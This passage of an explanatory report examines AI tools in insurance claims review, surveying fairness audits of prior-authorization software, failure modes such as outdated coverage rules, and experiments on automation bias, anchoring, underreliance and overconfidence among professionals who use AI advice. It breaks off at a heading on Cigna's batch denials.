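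She is unlikely to notice the pattern from her own workload either. If she sees ten requests from each group in a day, she should expect about four refusals in one group and seven in the other. Software that refused both groups at the same 55% rate would produce a gap of three or more by chance on about one day in four. Over all 200 requests, chance would almost never produce a gap of 30, but someone has to add up the decisions by group to see the pattern, and the files may not record which group a patient belongs to.

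Anterior, which sells prior authorization software, did this kind of count on its own product and got a more reassuring result. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real cases under 27 medical guidelines, counting each disagreement as an error by the software. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, with the same two figures for younger and older adults. It was 5.9% for patients of low socioeconomic status and 5.7% for those of high status. The researchers inferred socioeconomic status from the type of insurance.

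The result for race was inconclusive. The rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but only 920 cases had usable information on race. With so few cases, the test had about an even chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points.

Even the clearer results don't rule out bias. The software either recommends approval or sends the case to a person, so it can wrongly approve a request or escalate one unnecessarily. Selvaraj and colleagues combined the two errors. If one group had five wrongful approvals and one unnecessary escalation per 100 cases, and another group had the reverse, both would have an error rate of 6%, but the second group would face more delays. They also used nurses as the standard, so any bias the nurses share with the software counts as a correct answer. The nurses reviewed the cases after the software had, so if they could see its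 recommendation, anchoring may have reduced disagreements.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests now have successors, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers were using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by October 2026, when *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) collected its results. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 97% of that test's 1,273 medical exam questions correctly. The error rates above are probably too high for the best current models, so they may apply mainly to insurers that keep an older model in their software long after a better one comes out.

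A newer model isn't always better at a particular job. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 17.3% of its attempts at utilization review, compared with 41.3% for the older Opus 4.6 in the same software. The test included only 25 such tasks, each attempted three times, so chance may explain part of the difference. But an insurer that upgraded without testing could have made its tool worse, and its reviewers would have had to catch more errors without knowing that anything had changed.

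### Failures that leave no trace in the file

Even a capable model will make mistakes if the insurer gives it bad data or outdated rules. Mello and colleagues describe three such failures, and a reviewer could read the whole file carefully without noticing any of them.

One error comes from training a model on past denials, because wrongful denials that nobody appealed count as correct answers. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the US public programme mainly for older people) in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded, so the denials that nobody appealed probably include mistakes too. Suppose an insurer wrongly denied 100 requests for the same scan, and five patients appealed and won. Even if the insurer corrected those five records, the model would be trained on 95 wrongful denials and five approvals, and would recommend denying the next request.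 The reviewer would see a recommendation that fits how the insurer has always treated such requests.

The corrections may also come from an unrepresentative group. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act as patient advocates, cites evidence that people with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. A model could therefore learn to correct the insurer's mistakes on richer patients' claims while still repeating its mistakes on poorer patients' claims.

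Software can also fail because medical records often leave out patients' social circumstances, such as whether they have help at home. It might predict that a woman can leave a rehabilitation unit after ten days because patients with similar injuries usually do, even though she lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. A reviewer reading the same record would find nothing that contradicts the prediction, and would have to suspect a problem and ask. Anterior's comparison couldn't have detected this failure because the nurses worked from the same documents as the software, so a fact missing from those documents wouldn't have caused a disagreement.

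The third error is applying an outdated coverage rule. Suppose an insurer reduces its physiotherapy requirement for knee surgery from six weeks to four, but nobody updates the software. The software then recommends denying surgery to a patient who has had five weeks of physiotherapy. It describes her treatment accurately and applies the old rule correctly, so a reviewer will catch the error only by remembering the change or looking up the current policy. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of US coverage rules for training and testing AI, warns that many tools in use lack access to authoritative rules but have plenty of access to inaccurate text. Seo and colleagues' test doesn't measure this risk, because they gave every model the official guideline.

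Better software design could make an outdated rule easier to spot. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, built a system that finds the relevant policy text and shows a human reviewer the facts and rules behind its conclusion. One of the three works at Optum AI, part of the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare. They report a 4.5% improvement in F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a 44% reduction in the cost of running the model. A reviewer who sees "six weeks" quoted beside the patient's five might remember that the rule changed. The insurer could also look for the error across files by checking whether denials for too little physiotherapy fell after it relaxed the requirement.

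## Experiments on whether professionals follow wrong AI advice

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests insurance claims reviewers for automation bias by giving them files with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and counting how many they accept. The best evidence comes from studies of other professionals, including pathologists, radiologists, benefits caseworkers, and hiring and lending staff. Like claims reviewers, they use training and experience to judge one case after another, and they are free to reject the AI's advice.

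### Caseworkers, medical coders and fraud analysts

The experiment closest to claims work tested caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other public benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

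They then looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so they missed roughly three in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right. This is the most worrying result, because most caseworkers could answer these questions without help. The figure is imprecise because there were only four easy questions, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty. On the hard questions, caseworkers with a wrong suggestion did worse than if they had guessed.

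The participants also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and they followed a bad chatbot about as often as a good one.

These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to use Google or other tools, whereas a claims reviewer can check the policy. The experiment therefore shows how easily people abandon what they already know for a confident-looking answer, but not how many wrong answers reviewers would still accept after a proper check.

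Medical coders turn patients' records into the diagnosis codes that help determine what a hospital is paid. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for a note. Fifteen participants in Norway and Sweden each coded ten long notes and ten short ones, using the tool for one set. On long notes, the median time was about 122 seconds with the tool and 270 without it. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on long notes, and 70% and 60% on short ones, but differences that small could be due to chance.

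The trial's results on speed are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about automation bias because the trial didn't include deliberately wrong suggestions. Coders using the tool still got 47 of 150 notes wrong. Some may have picked a wrong code because the tool suggested it, and others may have ignored a correct suggestion, but the trial didn't distinguish between these errors.

In two older experiments, fraud analysts decided faster when they saw a model's risk score for each transaction, but the effect on accuracy differed. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), they were about 25% faster but less accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), they were almost 30 seconds faster per decision and more accurate, because they rejected fewer legitimate transactions. The score also made them more confident.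 They were sure of 24% of their decisions, compared with 12% without it, and escalated fewer than half as many transactions. Escalating less saves time when the score is right, but it also means that fewer doubtful cases reach a second person when the score is wrong.

### How researchers measure automation bias

Comparing people's overall accuracy with and without AI isn't enough to detect automation bias. If the AI is usually right, people can follow all of its mistakes and still do better on average.

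In a more direct method, each person judges a case alone, then again with the AI's advice. Researchers take the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and count how often the person abandoned the correct answer. They call each such change a *negative consultation*.

Suppose a nurse reviews 100 coverage requests alone and gets 80 right. She later reviews them with AI that is wrong about 20 of them:

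| | AI right (80 requests) | AI wrong (20 requests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nurse right with AI | 74 | 12 | 86 |

In the 16 cases where the nurse was right at first and the AI was wrong, she gave up her answer four times, or 25%. The insurer might overlook this and conclude that the tool is safe, because her overall accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. The 25% rate measures how well she resists bad advice. Dividing the four cases by all 100 requests gives an automation bias rate of 4%, which is also correct but depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. That rate would fall if the insurer bought a better tool, even if the nurse were no more careful.

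People also change their minds without advice. To find out how many of the four changes the AI caused, researchers would need a similar group of nurses who reviewed the requests twice without it. Gosciak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, but with that design they couldn't tell which individuals gave up a correct answer.

Both methods measure errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, researchers would need files with a problem the AI failed to flag, such as a duplicate bill.

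### Pathologists and wrong cell counts

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the before-and-after method with 28 people who work with tissue samples: 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of staff. Each person estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with AI predictions. The predictions, including the errors, came from real software, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

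The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of DNA test needs at least that proportion of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the proportion, the laboratory may run the test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with AI, participants moved from their original side of the 25% line to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so on this measure, switching made the answers worse overall. But their estimates still improved on average, with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12.

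Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 abandoned correct answers by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. The 7% is comparable to the 4% in the nurse example, not the 25%, because it is a share of all estimates rather than of the cases where the participant had been right and the AI wrong. The results don't include the number of such cases, so the share of correct answers abandoned is unknown. If there were 150, for example, it would be about 25%.

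Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, and someone who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later.

**Anchoring.** Participants also moved their estimates partway towards the AI's prediction. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the AI then predicts 40%, her final estimate would be about 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%, leaving out the model's constant term. This is above the 25% line, even though she did not accept the AI's answer.

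The same thing could happen with a repair bill. If an adjuster would have put the damage at $2,000 and the software estimates $1,200, she would settle on about $1,600 using the same weights. An insurer that tracked overrides would record this as a disagreement, even though the software had lowered her estimate by almost $400.

Moving towards advice can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates often gives a better one. The participants also showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their initial estimates and 0.30 when it was further away, so the worse advice still influenced them considerably.

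**Time pressure.** Participants made half of their estimates with a ten-second countdown on the screen.

| With AI | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight of the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average reliance on AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

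The countdown made people rely more on the AI, but it didn't make them abandon correct answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that it made automation bias more severe, because the errors in the affected cases were larger. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied so much that a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

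A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a busy day. The researchers acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because each one is timed. Someone with a long queue can choose which cases to hurry, and may skip checking the AI's answer precisely when it looks plausible.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate. The average rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was borderline. Those who were more confident after seeing the AI's prediction relied on it more. Confidence may have led them to follow the AI, or they may have felt reassured because their answer was close to the AI's. Either way, a reviewer's confidence is not good evidence that she has checked the claim file.

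### How much experience helps

More experienced participants in the pathology experiment relied less on the AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience groups, from under five years to over 15. But only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

A study of radiologists found a similar pattern and a far larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

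| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The harm from wrong advice is smaller than these gaps, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so their unaided accuracy may have been lower than 80%. Still, even the very experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. A senior medical director may resist bad advice better than a new nurse reviewer, but an insurer can't assume that seniority prevents these errors.

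Experience made less difference among the caseworkers in Los Angeles, whose accuracy was only weakly associated with their years in the job. This is possibly because most of them worked on a dozen or more programmes, so a long career didn't necessarily mean much practice with the rules in the test. A claims examiner who moves from motor to injury claims might have the same problem.

Knowing about AI may not help much either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But people with more background in AI weren't detectably less likely to follow it, so the cadets must have differed in some other way, such as how seriously they took the task. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason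 to doubt that teaching reviewers how language models work is enough to make them catch errors.

Studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. This offers insurers only limited reassurance, because the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

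### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money to simulate a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

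Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. The warning did not stop the AI from changing who got the job or the loan.

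The professionals didn't follow the AI very closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject advice from software, and not as automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people were equally likely to follow either system but leaves out how little they followed both, so a reader could easily conclude that they had obeyed the AI blindly.

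The Commission's experiment shows that people can reject much of an AI's advice and still make decisions that, as a whole, reflect its bias. An insurer that takes a high override rate as proof of independent judgement may therefore be mistaken. The same could happen with the borderline surgery requests discussed in the last section, where each refusal looked reasonable and a racial disparity appeared only in the totals.

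However, the experiment is a poor test of whether people can spot a factual mistake. The generic AI's advice was discriminatory, but most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. They faced a conflict between fairness and profit, which is a different problem from noticing an error, such as a summary that leaves out six weeks of physiotherapy.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest how people handle that conflict at work. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override AI.

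### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust AI too little. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, described two such experiments in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. In one, people checked whether statements were true with help from an AI system that estimated the probability that each was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it put the probability at 95%.

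Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, and it rates 100 statements as 95% likely to be true. Accepting all 100 would give about 95 right answers. A fact-checker who overrode ten at random would probably turn nine or ten right answers into wrong ones and correct one mistake at most. She can beat the AI only if more than half of the statements she overrides are false.

Moehring's team attributed most of the problem to overconfidence. The fact-checkers acted as if their own information was more accurate than it was. Overconfidence can therefore make people rely too little on AI, which is the opposite of automation bias, and telling them to trust themselves more could make them worse at the job.

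The other experiment involved more than 225 radiologists and an AI system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, giving them the AI's assessments didn't improve their accuracy. They became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring said the radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight. They also treated each assessment as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

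Claims reviewers could easily make that second mistake. Suppose a hospital's fax is missing the page that records a patient's physiotherapy. The AI concludes that she hasn't had any, and the nurse reads the same fax and agrees. Both conclusions come from the same incomplete file, even though they feel like two opinions. Their agreement should make the nurse more confident that the fax doesn't mention physiotherapy, but not that the patient didn't have it.

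Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers followed many of a chatbot's wrong suggestions but also rejected many correct ones. On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct got only 65% right. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was widest above 90%. The researchers call this an "AI underreliance plateau".

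An insurer with an accurate tool would face the same trade-off. If its nurses became more suspicious of every recommendation, they might catch more wrongful denials but also delay claims the tool had correctly approved. The insurer needs them to disagree with the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and the caseworkers were bad at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

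### How far the results apply to claims

We should expect some claims reviewers to follow wrong advice too. Like these professionals, they make similar judgements over and over with the same software, often about rules or records that take time to check. Habit may also matter, since the caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often were more likely to agree with it again.

The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and may have remembered some of their own. But a reviewer at work usually sees the AI's output first. A nurse who starts from an AI summary has no earlier opinion of her own, so anchoring could be stronger.

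Disagreeing with AI advice is also harder at work than in most of these experiments, where rejecting the advice took no more effort than accepting it. Reversing the preliminary denials that Mello described takes more effort than letting them stand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took more effort. Reviewers may therefore let more errors through than the laboratory results suggest.

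The frequency of errors could affect the result in either direction. The AI was wrong in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and the worst chatbot was wrong almost half the time. If an insurer's tool were wrong in one file out of 50, its reviewers would have far fewer bad recommendations to follow, but they might stop looking for them. An experiment with frequent errors can't measure how alert a reviewer would be after 49 good recommendations in a row.

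No participant had a manager who counted completed files or an employer that saved money when they refused a request. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment earned only about €4 to €6 each, and nobody lost access to medical care because of their choices. An insurer's targets could lead a reviewer to accept an AI denial that she would have questioned in a laboratory. But she might also check more carefully because a real patient is waiting for an operation.

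The experiments were also short. The caseworkers spent around 37 seconds on each of 45 questions, or about half an hour in total. A claims reviewer may handle thousands of files with the same tool and could learn where it tends to fail, but only if someone tells her when she has approved a mistake.

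## Experiments on how well people judge their own AI-assisted work

People who answer test questions with AI help usually overestimate how well they did. People who take the same test without AI can overestimate themselves just as much, so the overestimate alone doesn't show that AI makes people overconfident. Researchers have mostly run these experiments on students and online volunteers rather than claims reviewers, and have usually measured confidence in an answer or a score rather than in one's ability to catch the software's mistakes.

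### How researchers measure overconfidence

The simplest method is to ask people after a test how many questions they got right, then subtract their real score from their estimate. An examiner who thinks she decided 17 of 20 claims correctly, but got 13 right, has overestimated her score by four.

Researchers measure calibration by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. If a nurse reviews ten files, is 90% sure of each decision, and gets only seven right, her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 20 percentage points. Ten files are too few to show that she is overconfident, because a well-calibrated nurse would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A well-calibrated nurse would very rarely get as few as 70 out of 100 right.

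Ratings also show whether people know which of their answers are doubtful. The nurse was equally sure of all ten decisions, so her ratings don't help identify the three wrong ones. A colleague might also get seven right, but be 95% sure of those seven and only 40% sure of the other three, so she would know which files need a second look. Researchers measure this ability with a score called the AUC. The nurse would score 0.5, the same as chance, and her colleague would score a perfect 1.

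### Estimating a score after using ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT-4o was open beside each question, and participants had to consult it at least once per question. On average, they answered 13 questions correctly but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly. In an earlier study, people without AI averaged 9.5 on the same questions.

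The participants also overrated ChatGPT. On average, they guessed it would have solved almost 18 questions alone, but it averaged 13.65. A few people gave impossible answers above 20, so the average guess is imprecise. They thought they would have solved only 11.6 without it. Much of their apparent overconfidence in themselves may therefore have been overconfidence in the tool.

In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added a group without AI and offered everyone a small payment for estimating their score accurately:

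| Group | Actual score (out of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so there was no clear difference in bias. The first experiment had suggested that AI roughly doubled the bias, but it relied on the earlier study's participants for comparison, which makes the second experiment the fairer test. People misjudged their AI-assisted work, but the AI may not have been the reason. The title of a news article from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes further than the evidence.

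Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their mistakes. On a 100-point scale, people with ChatGPT averaged 86 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. Those without it averaged 78 and 73. In both groups, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. If claims reviewers were similar, an insurer that asked them to escalate only the decisions they felt unsure about would miss many of the wrong ones.

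Claims reviewers may differ from the participants, because reviewers do the same kind of work every day and most participants had never taken this test. But the test was easier than reviewing a claim in one respect, since each question contained everything needed to answer it and a claim file can be missing a page.

### Whether knowing more about AI helps

Fernandes and colleagues also gave the ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy. People who reported more technical understanding didn't get more test questions right, but they overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments.

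A correlation of 0.2 is weak and means that technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. The questionnaire also relied on self-ratings and did not test knowledge. People who rate themselves generously would probably overstate both their knowledge of AI and their score, which could produce the correlation even if AI knowledge had no effect.

The result suggests that people who feel knowledgeable about AI aren't better judges of their own work with it, but it doesn't show that teaching reviewers about AI would make them more overconfident. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that AI literacy "might be very technical" and may not help people use AI well.

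### Confidence in wrong answers

AI can greatly increase people's confidence when its advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. In one of their five experiments, 812 people answered six questions each. These are the results for those with no money at stake:

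| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People's confidence was close to their accuracy when they worked without AI, but far above it when they worked with AI. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17%, but average confidence was still 73.5.

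In another of the experiments, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much claims software. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, or from 39% to 7% when they could lose money. Claims reviewers can decline to answer by asking for more documents or passing the file to a colleague. If a suggested answer makes them less likely to do either, the harm will be greatest on files that lack a necessary fact. Seo and colleagues found that AI models were also least reliable on such files.

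The size of the effect probably won't carry over to claims, because an insurer wouldn't keep a tool that was almost always wrong. Film trivia also gives people little to reason with, while a nurse has a medical record. But *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found a similar pattern with reasoning questions, which people could work out for themselves. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, using a chatbot raised confidence even when the chatbot made errors. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that confidence was 11.7% higher than among people who worked without AI.

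Other studies have found no such increase. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), AI made people's answers about videos much more accurate, but their confidence stayed about the same. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. People in every group underestimated their test scores, and those who had practised with AI were no worse at judging themselves. That experiment measured confidence in one's unaided ability, so it provides little evidence about checking AI output.

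### How a fluent summary can feel like understanding

Psychologists use the term "illusion of understanding" for cases where people read or hear an explanation and wrongly believe they understand the subject. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) adds that they must also think the explanation is good. An AI summary of a claim file could produce this illusion.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study by the psychologists Koriat and Bjork, who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt easy to process. For example, a nurse reviewing a request for knee surgery might have a 60-page record full of abbreviations, repeated notes and conflicting dates, along with an AI summary of six clear sentences. She might take the ease of reading the summary as a sign that she understands the case.

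People also use ease of reading as a clue to whether something is true, according to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026). In its experiment, readers rated fluent false text slightly higher than true text, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Ease of reading was a more useful clue when writing a polished account took effort and often some knowledge of the subject, but AI can now write one about anything.

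Confusion normally prompts people to check an answer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that fluent AI answers remove some of that prompt, especially for novices. The nurse who reads a fluent answer therefore has less reason to open the record.

A claims reviewer could read an AI summary perfectly and still misunderstand the patient's case if the summary leaves out physiotherapy. The six sentences still fit together, and nothing shows that the treatment is missing. On a form with a box marked "physiotherapy", she would at least see an empty box.

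Claims reviewers with clinical experience may still misunderstand a file if they rely on an AI summary. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. The researchers thought this might be because AI summaries often omit critical details.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well people thought they understood a concept with how well they could explain it. Each of the 85 participants, mostly students, used one of four chatbots to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with a standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded their explanations at 1.90 out of 3. Those whose chatbot had them explain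 the concept themselves rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, but their explanations scored higher, at 2.36.

The difference in grades on the concept could be due to chance. The evidence from the puzzle is stronger, because people whose chatbot gave guided hints did significantly better than those with the standard one. But every group used AI, so the experiment can't show whether the standard chatbot's users judged themselves any worse than people with a textbook would have. It also measured how well people understood the subject rather than the AI.

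In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations made people feel that they understood the decisions better and made them trust the system more. The study measured perceived understanding and trust, so if an insurer adds written reasons to its software's recommendations, reviewers' satisfaction with those reasons doesn't prove that they understand the recommendations.

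Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the fluency account. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model to predict reading times and found that AI rewrites should take about 1.6% longer per word than human text. Their predicted total reading time was slightly lower only because they were shorter. The nurse's summary may feel easy mainly because it is six sentences long. If so, a short summary by a colleague could mislead her in the same way.

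AI summaries can improve real understanding too. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people scored higher on comprehension questions after using an interactive AI summary than after reading a fixed summary written by a person. They could ask the AI questions, which may have helped. But a reviewer can only ask about an omitted treatment if she thinks there might have been one.

### Confidence and checking at work

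A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, usually called the Microsoft survey, asked people whose jobs are closer to claims review. The 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) says that those who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the AI's output reported more.

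In this survey, people who were more confident in their ability to evaluate AI output also checked it more. That confidence is very close to confidence in catching the AI's mistakes, so the finding complicates the usual warning about overconfident reviewers. Nurses may be more likely to look for errors if they believe they can find them.

Lee and colleagues' survey relied entirely on self-report. The paper's title, as listed in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), includes the words "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". The researchers did not count how many errors people caught, and people who think of themselves as good checkers are likely to say that they check carefully. Less critical thinking may also be reasonable when the AI is good at the task.

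Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people doing simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. On average, participants used AI more than they thought and overestimated how much time and effort it saved. If an insurer asks reviewers how often they rely on AI summaries, the reviewers may underestimate it even when they answer honestly.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of problem-solving. As they used AI more, they overestimated their performance by a wider margin, particularly on complex problems, but became less confident that they could verify the AI's output. Claims reviewers who followed this pattern would doubt their ability to check the software and still believe that most of their decisions were right.

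How people use AI output may depend on their expertise as well as their confidence. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. However, people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to finish less of the task. A claims reviewer with a daily quota of files would face the same trade-off.

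## Records of how review has worked in practice: time, targets and authority

People often call a reviewer a rubber stamp if she signs almost everything the software recommends, but she might do so for any of three reasons. She may trust the tool more than she should, which is automation bias. She may have no time to open the file. Or she may suspect the tool is wrong but not feel free to disagree, because her employer sets targets or punishes people who miss them. These reasons can overlap. For example, a nurse with two minutes for each file may come to trust a tool she never has time to check.

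Most of the experiments tested trust. Only the pathology study used a countdown, which was a poor imitation of a long queue. Records of review at insurers contain much more about time and authority, but they come mainly from journalists, politicians and people suing the insurers, and the companies dispute many of the allegations.

### Cigna's batch denials

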